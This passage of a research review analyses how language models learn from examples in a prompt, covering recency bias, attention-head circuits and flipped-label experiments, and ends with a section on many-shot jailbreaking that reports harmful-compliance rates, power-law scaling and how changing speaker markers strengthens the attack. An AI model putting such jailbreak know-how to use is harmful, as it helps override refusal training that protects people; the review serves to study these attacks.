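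Han and colleagues also averaged GPT-J's attention over the SST-2 test prompts and found that attention to the demonstrations generally concentrated on their labels. A vote over the demonstrations requires this pattern because it counts their labels, but many other accounts in which the model reads labels also predict it.

The researcher and the model may also measure closeness differently. BM25 compares words and the sentence embeddings compare meanings, but an attention head uses its own comparison. Miftachov and colleagues point out that ordinary attention uses different functions to represent the query and the examples, so its weights aren't distances in a shared space. An example could therefore be close to the query in meaning and still get little attention from a given head.

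### Recency in the heads that read labels

Zhao and others had shown by 2021, and Lu and others by 2022, that reordering the same demonstrations can change accuracy. Explanations of the effect came later, so none of them predicted it.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, trace recency bias to the comparison that attention heads make. On prompts with "foo" and "bar" as labels, intervening in only 1% of the heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, well below what guessing between two labels would give. They hypothesize that these heads perform the kind of lookup described in the previous section, and use this to explain both recency bias and majority-label bias, the tendency to give whichever label is most common in the prompt. Corrections based on the hypothesis reduced recency bias by 17% and majority-label bias by 22%. Most of both biases remained,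 so the hypothesis may be incomplete or the corrections too weak.

Position can affect this comparison because many current models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on where they are in the prompt, so the score of a match depends on both its content and its distance. Gao and Gao found that the attention score in the reader heads of their lookup circuit rises by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last. The last label therefore gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start.

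This is large compared with a single reader's preference for labels of the right class, which Gao and Gao put at only 0.2 to 0.4 nats. Suppose a prompt has twelve demonstrations, with the six that match the query first and the six that don't match last. If the score rises evenly by 0.85 nats over the prompt, each non-matching label has an advantage of 0.46 nats over the matching label six places before it. That exceeds the reader's preference, so the reader gives more attention to the non-matching label. With a rise of 0.5 nats, the advantage is 0.27 nats, which only some readers could overcome.

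### Heads that push back

The whole model depends less on the order of the demonstrations than its readers do. In Qwen3-4B, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against whichever label came last. Removing all of them left the model biased towards the most recent label and raised the margin by 1.39 nats on average, compared with 0.22 for removing 24 random heads. The brakes therefore make the model less dependent on order, but also less confident in the right answer on average.

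The balance changes with the length of the prompt. With six demonstrations, the brakes bias the model against the latest label. With twelve, they roughly cancel the readers' pull towards it, but only on average, so shuffling the demonstrations can still change the answer to a single prompt.

Testing heads one at a time can miss the brakes. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head from layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, and by no more than 0.03 for 271 of the 288 heads. Removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. In SmolLM3, by contrast, three heads account for most of the order effect.

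Gao and Gao expected the brakes to grow stronger if a model practised on long lists of demonstrations, where following the latest label reduces accuracy. They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen for 400 steps, one on prompts with many demonstrations and the other on prompts with few. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the copy trained on many demonstrations and by 1.44 in the other. Contrary to the prediction, the brakes hadn't strengthened in either copy. The readers changed instead, and removing them did about three times as much damage in both copies as before. Longer training might still affect the brakes, but nobody yet knows what determines their strength.

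### Order in long prompts

The order of demonstrations matters less in long prompts, provided it is random. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and found that, on every classification dataset, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten.

By contrast, sorting the demonstrations by label hardly mattered when there were few, but with 1,169 it lowered a Llama-2 model's accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model represents an example better when examples with other labels are nearby, and that this works only over fairly short distances.

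A vote that gives more weight to later examples could explain both results. In a long random list, every label has some examples near the start and some near the end, so the advantage of late positions mostly averages out. Sorting by label prevents this because only a few labels get the late positions. But training on the examples one at a time would also give more weight to the last ones, and sorting by label would hurt it too. These experiments therefore don't distinguish retrieval from implicit gradient descent that processes examples one at a time.

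Order can also matter because a language model has a mask that stops each position from using later ones. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analysed a single layer of simplified attention on prompts with several regression tasks in a row. Without the mask, the layer pools the examples from every task, so the order of the tasks has no effect. With the mask, its answer on each task is based on an average of that task and all the earlier ones.

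For example, suppose the first task is to multiply x by 1 and the second is to multiply it by 3. With plenty of examples of each, the masked layer gets the first task about right but multiplies by about 2 on the second. If the order is reversed, it does well at multiplying by 3 and badly at multiplying by 1. This explains how one task can interfere with another, but not recency bias within a single task, because the final query can attend to all of that task's examples whatever their order.

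### Order when the prior is weak

The model's prior may determine how much order matters. Kim tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations on eight types of task, from naming capitals to arbitrary pairs of letters and numbers. Recency effects were 43% stronger on tasks where the model's prior was weak.

The evidence is weaker than Kim's statistics suggest. Kim reports a correlation of −0.49 between the strength of the prior and the recency effect, with a p-value of 0.033. But over eight tasks, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.2. Either the analysis used more data points than the eight Kim lists, or the p-value is wrong.

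Kim also looked at 11 wrong answers that OPT-1.3B gave in 24 tests, and attributed eight of them to recency bias. But this category included any answer copied from the wrong demonstration, not just from the last one, so the eight cases are evidence that the model retrieved from the wrong demonstration, but not that it favored recent ones. None of the 11 wrong answers was the one the model would have given without demonstrations.

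Order seems to have much less effect on whether the model recognizes the task. When Kim moved information about the type of task from one prompt to another in Llama-2-7B, the transfer worked almost equally well for all 24 orders, and the model put between 90.7% and 99.4% of its probability on answers of the transferred type. This suggests that order mainly affects which particular answer the model retrieves, and has little effect on its summary of what kind of answer to give. That would fit a combination of function vectors and retrieval, although the wrong answers came from a different model.

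### Moving all the demonstrations together

Researchers can also move the whole group of demonstrations without changing their order. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, or before or after the question in the user's message. They tested ten open models on eight tasks.

Placing the demonstrations early in the prompt usually worked best, and the start of the system prompt gave the largest average improvement on the four tasks whose averages were compared. With a small Qwen model on AG News, moving the demonstrations from their usual place just before the question changed up to 45.5% of the predictions. Larger models' predictions generally changed less, but the best position varied. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3 70B did much better with the demonstrations after the question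 than at the start of the system prompt, while Llama 3 3B did much worse.

A simple preference for recent text doesn't explain this, because it should usually give demonstrations in the system prompt less effect than the same ones next to the question. A vote that gives later positions extra weight also predicts little change in which label wins, because moving the whole group puts every demonstration farther from the question by roughly the same distance. The move could change the demonstrations' influence relative to the instructions or the prior, but the vote doesn't predict whether that influence would rise or fall.

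Putting the demonstrations after the question changes more than distance, because the causal mask then lets the demonstration tokens attend to the question but not the reverse. The system prompt also has a special role in models that have learned to follow it. These experiments therefore show that the placement of demonstrations matters, but they don't separate the possible causes.

### Adding position and a prior to the vote

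Similarity alone predicts that closer examples should help, that the benefit should shrink as the pool of random examples grows, and that distant demonstrations needn't read one another. To cover the other results, a voting account needs two extra terms:

```
log-odds of A over B = prior
    + log( sum of exp(similarity + position), demonstrations labelled A )
    − log( sum of exp(similarity + position), demonstrations labelled B )
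```

The prior explains the models' lead on SST-2. Suppose the query is a positive review, but seven of the ten examples are negative, and all ten are equally similar to it. The vote adds log(3/7), or −0.85 nats, to the log-odds of "positive". If the prior from the review's wording adds 2 nats, the total is 1.15, and the model gives the right answer with a probability of 76%. With made-up labels the prior is zero, and the probability falls to 30%.

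The same formula explains why order should matter more when the prior is weak. With made-up labels, a vote of six to four contributes 0.41 nats, so a shift of half a nat from reordering can reverse the answer. If a 2-nat prior supports the same answer, the same shift doesn't change it. The pattern Kim reports would then follow from adding the terms, without any change in how the model treats recent examples.

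Adding a prior makes retrieval much harder to distinguish from the Bayesian account, which also adds a prior to the evidence from the demonstrations. Recency doesn't help distinguish the two, since neither account predicts it.

The position term describes what researchers have measured, and its value depends on the model and the length of the prompt. The net effect in Qwen changes between six and twelve demonstrations, so a value from short prompts may not hold for prompts with hundreds. Testing the term properly would mean fitting it on one set of orders and then predicting which answers change under new orders and in longer prompts. If every demonstration in a jailbreak prompt shows the same kind of compliance, reordering them cannot change the outcome of the vote, but position could matter a lot if some of the demonstrations are refusals.

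## Examples with flipped labels

When the demonstrations and the ordinary meaning of the labels favour the same answer, it's hard to tell how much each contributes. Researchers can make them conflict by putting wrong labels on the demonstrations, using either random or flipped labels. These two methods test different things, and the early results look contradictory only if we treat the methods as the same.

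Flipping the labels in a prompt of film reviews marks every favorable review "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive". The prompt still shows a consistent rule, unlike a prompt with random labels, where a coin toss decides each label.

Suppose a model works by pure lookup, without a prior, and the query is a good review. Six of the demonstrations are also good reviews. If the labels are flipped, all six are labeled "negative", so the model should answer "negative" and its accuracy against the true labels should fall far below 50%. If the labels are random, the six labels split about evenly, so the model should do no better than guessing.

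### Early results with wrong labels

Contrary to the prediction, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended more on whether the demonstrations showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format to use. A model that only copied labels would have done no better than chance, so these models must have got most of their answers from what they already knew.

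In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead, using 16 demonstrations per class on two-class tasks. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that followed the flipped labels completely would have scored 9.7%, so the result is close to what pure lookup predicts. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and small models generally hardly changed their answers.

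Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of words emerges with scale. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted every GPT-3 model as small, including one with about 175 billion weights, on the grounds that they all behaved alike. The sizes of the OpenAI models that did follow the flipped labels weren't public. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models also resisted flipped labels. They usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even in the longest prompts tested.

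A vote with a prior, as in the previous section, can explain both kinds of result. Random labels mostly cancel out, so the prior determines the answer, while flipped labels all count against the prior. Accuracy with random labels should therefore be roughly halfway between accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with flipped ones. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports roughly this pattern in GPT-J. After 40 demonstrations, accuracy was 28 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels. Fifteen points is a much bigger loss than "barely" suggests, so the harm from random labels evidently depends on the model and the tasks.

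### Where wrong labels take effect

Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 datasets to find where inside the model wrong labels change the answer. For tasks with more than two labels, they rotated the labels so that each class always received the same wrong one. This let them check whether the models were following the examples or just becoming less accurate. GPT-J's preference for the demonstrated wrong label over the others doubled by 40 demonstrations, so it was at least partly following the examples.

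Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into an answer as if that layer were the last. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations were right or wrong, but it then diverged sharply. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy with wrong labels got worse, and on all but one dataset GPT-J did better when they stopped it after layer 16 than when they let it finish.

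They switched off either all the attention heads or all the MLPs in the late layers to see which components were responsible. The table gives average accuracy against the true labels, in percent.

| Model | Wrong labels, intact | Wrong labels, late heads off | Wrong labels, late MLPs off | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
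| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, the late heads account for almost all the damage the late layers do. But switching them off didn't help at all in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, so the finding may not generalise.

Halawi and colleagues also searched for what they call false induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the query's class and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. Removing five of them, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average. Most of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must also carry the wrong labels.

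A head that copies the label of a matching example will copy a correct label as readily as a false one, although the name suggests that it specialises in errors. The reader heads in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced copy labels in this way. Removing the five heads had almost no effect when the labels were correct, and the prior can explain why. Suppose the prior and the vote each add 1 nat. The total in favour of the true answer is then 2 nats with correct labels and zero with flipped labels. If removing the heads halves the vote, these totals become 1.5 and 0.5. With correct labels the model was already right and stays right, while with flipped labels it goes from a tie to the true answer. The heads could therefore produce this result by copying labels in the same way in both cases, although Halawi and colleagues suggest that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently.

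Models can also follow wrong examples without copying from them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where every sum in the examples is one too high. After "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", the answer to "3+3" should be 7, which isn't in the prompt. The study found that models work in two steps and infer the second from the results of the first. It argues that models handle false labels the same way, and it identified two more groups of heads that take part.

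When a prompt swaps two labels, lookup and rule-learning give the same answer. The model could look up which label followed other positive reviews, or it could recognize that the review is positive and apply a rule that swaps the labels. Rotating four labels could distinguish the two methods. If the prompt included examples from only three of the classes, each with its rotated label, a model that had learned the rotation could still work out the fourth label, but a model using lookup would have no examples of that class to look up.

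### Splitting the answer in two

Accuracy shows only whether a model followed the examples or the ordinary meanings of the labels. Gao and Gao measured how strongly each influenced the model, which makes theirs the most informative test of flipped labels so far. They wrote prompts with twelve demonstrations of natural categories, such as sentences about animals and sentences about food. Each prompt had two versions, one with the ordinary labels, "animal" and "food", and one with the two labels swapped.

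They counted the answer that the demonstrations call for as the right one in both versions. A positive margin on a flipped prompt therefore means that the model followed the examples against the meaning of the words. Gao and Gao call the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations R, and the part that follows word meaning P:

```
margin with natural labels = R + P
margin with flipped labels = R − P
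```

R is half the sum of the two margins, and P is half the difference. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, has an R of 1.07 nats and a P of 1.10. Its margin on flipped prompts is 1.07 − 1.10, or −0.03, which is practically a tie. The model with 8 billion weights has an R of 3.90 and a P of 2.85, so its margin is +1.05 and the demonstrated label is almost three times as likely as the other.

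These equations solve for two unknowns, R and P, from two measurements, so they will always fit, and getting −0.03 and +1.05 back isn't a successful prediction. The split becomes a real claim only if R and P also describe what happens in other prompts.

One such check goes against the simplest version, in which the demonstrations contribute the same amount whatever the labels are. R should then equal the margin with made-up labels, where word meaning can't help, but it is larger at every model size. In the 8-billion model, R is 3.90 nats, compared with 2.43 for "foo" and "bar" and 1.88 for rare invented words. Gao and Gao found that this is probably because a meaningful word can reach the output through many more heads. When they kept only the heads they had identified with made-up labels, Qwen3-4B lost 2.16 of its 2.86 nats of R. Adding back the 110 extra heads mentioned earlier returned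 R to roughly its normal level.

Another check would be to give the same sentences random labels. These should cancel on average, leaving a margin of about P in favour of the word's meaning, or 2.85 nats in the largest model. Gao and Gao don't report this test, which would also help distinguish a vote from implicit gradient descent. In gradient descent, demonstrations that the model would get wrong count for more, so flipped labels should move the answer further than correct ones do. Splitting the margin into halves hides any such difference.

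P mostly comes from outside the lookup circuit. Removing the MLPs that aren't part of the circuit caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with made-up ones. This split suggests that the lookup account could extend to jailbreaks, where a trained tendency to refuse would take the place of P and the harmful demonstrations would supply R. Gao and Gao tested only harmless labels, so it is still unknown whether refusal and R add up in this way.

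### Why larger models follow flipped labels

Gao and Gao removed the heads in the upper half of each Qwen3 model one at a time. Removing a reader lowers the margin. Removing a head that suppresses word meaning raises P. Gao and Gao call these heads brakes, the name they also use for heads that push against the most recent label. The last two columns of the table show the sum of the effects of the single removals, in nats.

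| Model size | R | P | Flipped margin | Readers' total effect | Total hold of brakes on word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 4.69 | 3.61 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 5.94 | 4.03 |

Gao and Gao propose that the demonstrations and word meaning are about equally strong in a small model, while in a large one the readers have a stronger effect and the brakes suppress word meaning more. They say this suppression is the only quantity they measured that rises with the flipped margin at every size. But the readers' total effect also rises at every size, and so do R and P. With only four models, nearly anything that grows with size will match the curve. Gao and Gao also tested 640 heads in each of the two larger models and only 288 in the smaller ones, which could raise the totals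 by itself.

The brakes seem necessary. If they had stayed at 1.73 nats in the 8-billion model while everything else grew, its flipped margin would have been about −1.25 instead of +1.05. But the share of word meaning they remove is similar at all four sizes, between 57% and 61%. This share is based on adding the brakes' hold to P, which roughly estimates how strong word meaning would be without them. The flipped margin therefore rises because R grows faster than the word meaning that remains. The estimate is rough because the effect of removing many heads together can differ from the sum of the single removals.

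Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and the switch that turns on label copying when a label repeats, so following flipped labels doesn't require a component that only large models have. The ability can still seem to appear suddenly if researchers measure accuracy, because a slow change in the margin has little effect on the most likely answer until the margin crosses zero.

Factors other than the number of weights also matter. Qwen3-4B slightly favours the flipped labels, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at following them in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. The tasks differed, but GPT-3 had more demonstrations to learn from.

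### Predictions that missed

Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before collecting these data. The table gives the ones that failed, apart from those about post-training.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The 1.7B model's flipped margin is negative | +0.14, with an interval that includes zero |
| The 0.6B model's margin with rare invented labels is below 0.3 | 0.62 |
| The brakes' total effect on the overall margin rises with every increase in size | 0.8, 1.2, 3.8, then 3.3 |
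| Adding the repeat signal clearly raises the margin at every size when no label repeats | No clear effect at 4B |
| Twice as much of the repeat signal works better than once at every size | A tie at 8B |
| At most ten more heads matter in the last layers of Qwen3-4B with natural labels | 37 |

Gao and Gao correctly predicted that the flipped margin would rise with model size. This was a fairly safe prediction, because Wei and colleagues had already reported the pattern and Gao and Gao set out to explain it. They were also right about a more specific prediction, that removing the late heads outside the circuit would help models follow flipped labels. Removing those heads added about 0.4 nats in SmolLM3 and Llama.

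Most of the account's wrong predictions are about the size of an effect, so they don't refute its general form. But they show that it can't yet predict how strong each of its parts will be in a new model. We would need those strengths to predict whether a particular model will follow flipped labels, because the outcome depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

### What post-training changed

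Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models less willing to follow flipped labels. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model, fell to as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. However, the tuned versions were better with labels like "foo" and "bar". Tuning apparently improved the models' ability to learn from demonstrations, but increased their reliance on the meaning of the label words even more.

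Gao and Gao expected something similar in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, with P rising and R staying the same. Instead, both grew to about two and a half times their original size, R from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and P from 2.52 to 6.75. The flipped margin rose only from 0.35 to 0.55, a change well within measurement uncertainty.

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 2.5 would have much the same effect, making the model more confident without changing its top answer. The lookup seems to have survived, since the heads from the base model still carried 79% of R when Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of the other heads. But the heads outside the circuit in the middle and upper layers now held back 4.9 nats of P, compared with about 2 in the base model.

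So the balance between examples and word meaning stayed nearly the same in Qwen but moved towards word meaning in PaLM. Different training methods may explain this. We can't generalize about post-training from one model, and post-training may not affect labels for animals and food the way it affects refusals.

### The claim that small models cannot flip labels

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, draws the much stronger conclusion that examples in a prompt can't change what labels mean to models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The study tested eight open models in this range on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

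The override rate is always zero because of how it is defined. Krishna Kumar counts an override only when the model's answer matches both the true label and the demonstrated label. But the study flips or rotates every label, so the two never match. For example, a positive review is shown with the label "negative". A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly, ignored them, or answered at random.

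Accuracy is more informative because, with two labels, any valid answer that isn't the true label must be the flipped one. Accuracy below 50% therefore means the model mostly followed the demonstrations. The table gives percentage accuracy against the true labels on SST-2, a set of film reviews.

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
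| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The base Llama model gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time after eight demonstrations. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, Mistral did so 63% of the time. Small models can therefore override word meaning, at least partly, but the effect varies widely between models, and Gemma-3-4B hardly changed. The tuned Llama model followed the flipped labels less than its base version, which matches what Wei and colleagues found in PaLM.

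The prompts also made flipping harder, because each began by telling the model to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG". That instruction supported the labels' normal meaning, which the examples contradicted. The experiment stopped at eight demonstrations, when accuracy was still falling, so it can't show that flipping is impossible. Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations.

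Krishna Kumar's argument is stronger for tasks with more than two labels. On news articles with four rotated topics, the tuned Llama model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the demonstrated one 20.8%. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong labels, it would have given the demonstrated one 18.7% of the time. The examples therefore made it less accurate without teaching it much of the new rule. The prompt had only eight examples, though, or about two per topic, and GPT-J needed up to 40 to show a clear preference for the demonstrated wrong labels.

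### Flipped labels in models without attention

Many retrieval accounts describe what attention heads do, but some language models have no attention heads. State-space models such as Mamba keep a fixed-size running summary of the text so far, so they can't access an earlier label directly. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2), three ordinary transformers, and two hybrids that combine state-space layers with attention. All seven models have between 1 and 1.5 billion weights.

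Each model received up to 32 demonstrations with consistently flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech, and the flipped label counted as correct. Every model did better with demonstrations than without. Most kept improving with more demonstrations, and the models with attention improved most.

Comparing this result with accuracy without demonstrations makes it look more impressive than it is. Suppose a model without demonstrations gives the ordinary label 70% of the time on a two-label task. Its accuracy is 30% when the flipped label counts as correct. If the demonstrations merely confused it into guessing at random, its accuracy would rise to 50%, a gain of 20 points without learning the new rule. Judging whether the models learned the flipped rule therefore requires their final accuracy, not just the gain.

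If Mamba did learn the rule, following flipped labels doesn't require softmax attention or induction heads in the usual sense. Mamba could still be using retrieval as a procedure, because a running summary could store a link between "complaint" and "positive" and apply it to the next complaint. The summary could hold only a limited number of links, which might be why models with attention gained more. But the formulas that Gao and Gao fitted to attention weights would apply only to transformers, and a full account of in-context learning would need to explain what the two kinds of model have in common.

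Function vectors don't clearly provide this common ground. Wang, Tse and Zhu extracted them from six of the models and added them to prompts without demonstrations. This usually helped on tasks that depend on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals. It helped much less on the tasks that require understanding a passage, which include the ones with flipped labels, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it made performance worse. In Mamba2, it made little difference on either kind of task. But these tests used ordinary labels, so the vectors could still matter more when the model has to learn a new rule.

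### Flipped labels as evidence against a prior

The Bayesian account predicts that a model will follow the usual meanings of the label words at first, then switch to the demonstrated labels once it has enough evidence. In Krishna Kumar's results on SST-2, the demonstrated labels had a stronger effect than word meaning by eight demonstrations in the two Llama-3.1-8B models, but not in the other six models. Bigelow and colleagues tested the prediction more precisely, using the formula they had used for personas. They rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, and steered the model towards or away from the rotated labels while varying the number of demonstrations.

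The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fit. The model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the rotated labels than to adopt a persona. This makes sense if the prior against calling good news "neutral" is stronger, or if each example is weaker evidence.

But the formula didn't predict the difference. Bigelow and colleagues refitted its four parameters for each task, so the fit on flipped labels could match whatever number of demonstrations the model needed. The held-out data again differed from the fitted data only in steering strength, so the high correlation mainly shows that the curves have the right shape. The evidence would have been much stronger if they had estimated the prior independently and used it to predict when the model would switch.

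As with personas, a lookup with a prior might produce similar curves, with P in place of the starting odds and R in place of the evidence. Under both accounts, random labels should cancel out, and the model should follow flipped labels when R exceeds P.

The formula and the circuit differ on what happens as the number of demonstrations grows. In the formula, evidence builds up more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the model always follows the flipped labels eventually. In the circuit, each reader seems to divide a fixed amount of attention among the matching labels. If that also holds for long prompts, and nothing else strengthens the signal, R should reach a ceiling, and a model whose P is above that ceiling should never switch. Researchers could test this by giving several hundred flipped examples to a model that still follows word meaning after a dozen, as Gemma-3-4B may do.

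## How harmful compliance grows with the number of examples

Many-shot jailbreaking uses up to several hundred examples to counter a model's training to refuse, whereas flipped-label prompts use a few examples to contradict the ordinary meaning of a word. Harmful compliance grows in a regular way with the number of examples, and each account of in-context learning has to explain that growth.

### The first measurements

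*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) gave the first systematic account of this growth. Earlier researchers had tried the attack with a few examples, and longer context windows made it possible to test hundreds. Anil and colleagues used three tasks: requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and harmless questions that the examples answer with insults. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and also gave personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

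"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports that the attack doesn't work at all on Claude 2.0 with five examples but works consistently with 256. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for four kinds of harmful request.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
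| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

"Consistently" is too strong for this task, since Claude 2.0 still refused most violent or hateful requests after 205 examples. It fits the other two tasks better. On questions about psychopathy, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after more than 128 examples. The rate of insulting responses passed 50% after about eight examples and 90% by 256, so it had probably started to rise by the fifth.

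Newer models show the same growth. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text, using up to twelve harmful examples (*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, 2026). In their text condition, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers rose from 11% to 47%, and Gemini 3.5's from 19% to 51%. We can't compare these rates with the table above, because the inputs were also adversarial in other ways and the models sometimes complied with no examples.

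### The power law

A rate of harmful answers reveals little while it is close to zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, which can rise a long way before any such answer appears. They averaged the negative logarithm of this probability over many questions and found that it follows a power law in n, the number of examples:

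```
−log P = C × n^(−α) + K
```

Lower values mean the attack works better. K is the lower limit that the curve approaches as prompts get very long. If K is zero, the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain, and the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the height of that line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and the exponent α sets how steeply the line falls.

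Suppose K is 0, C is 4 nats and α is 0.5. Multiplying the number of examples by four then halves −log P:

| Examples | −log P | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |

Doubling C to 8 delays the attack, because the model then needs four times as many examples to reach any given probability. Halving α to 0.25 has a larger effect when there are many examples, and the model then needs 256 examples instead of 16 to reach 37%. If α were zero, adding examples would not help the attack.

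Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no examples. Strictly, the formula can't describe that case, because it gives an infinite value at n = 0. They also tried a bounded version that levels off at both ends, replacing n^(−α) with (1 + n/n₀)^(−α), where n₀ is a constant. This version fitted better when there were few examples, though they acknowledge the extra parameter might be why.

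The probability of one particular answer also differs from the probability of complying. A harmful answer may run to a hundred words, and examples can make that exact answer more likely because the model copies their length and style, even if it is no more likely to comply. The personality questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single word.

### What changed the intercept and what changed the exponent

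Anil and colleagues also tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia and commonsense reasoning, and its loss on the right answers again followed a power law in the number of examples. They take this as some evidence that jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to block one without damaging the other. But two curves of the same shape can have different causes, and a better test would be whether removing the same components weakens both.

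Within the Claude 2.0 family, the exponent rose with model size, so larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This may not hold for every task. Anil and colleagues accurately fitted the results of an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions and a set of arithmetic problems by using the same exponent for every size and varying only the floor K. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

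Changing how the prompt marked the two speakers, by contrast, moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. To find out why, Anil and colleagues used the direction in the model's activations that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. When they replaced the usual markers with unrelated words, the activations at those words lined up with the correct speaker within the first few examples. After that, the model could presumably learn from the rest of the prompt as usual.

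Neither the Bayesian account nor literal induction had predicted this result, but both can accommodate it. A Bayesian account can explain it as a change in the prior that does not change the strength of each example. Literal induction also explains it, because a new marker also repeats in every example.

### Two mechanisms that produce a power law

Anil and colleagues also describe two simple mechanisms, inspired by induction heads, that would lead to a power law.

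In the first, the early layers gather each example's information at its last token. One attention head in a middle layer attends equally to all those tokens and carries their average to the query. The later layers then compute the answer from only the query and this average.

The average of n random examples differs from the long-run average by an error whose variance shrinks as 1/n. If the probability of a harmful answer curves as the average changes, small errors in opposite directions don't fully cancel, which leaves a term proportional to 1/n in the expected probability. For example, suppose the probability is 0.8 minus half the squared error, and the error from a single example has a variance of 0.4. The expected probability is then 0.8 − 0.2/n, which is 0.60 with one example, 0.75 with four and 0.79 with twenty.

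This is closer to a function vector than to retrieval, because the head attends equally to every example whatever the query. Anil and colleagues present it as a simplified version of the function-vector findings.

In the second mechanism, adding examples dilutes the attention that the first token receives. Suppose that token receives as much attention as twenty examples do. With n examples, the examples' share of attention is then n/(n + 20), which is 20% for five examples, 50% for twenty and 93% for 256. In long prompts, the first token's share shrinks roughly as 1/n.

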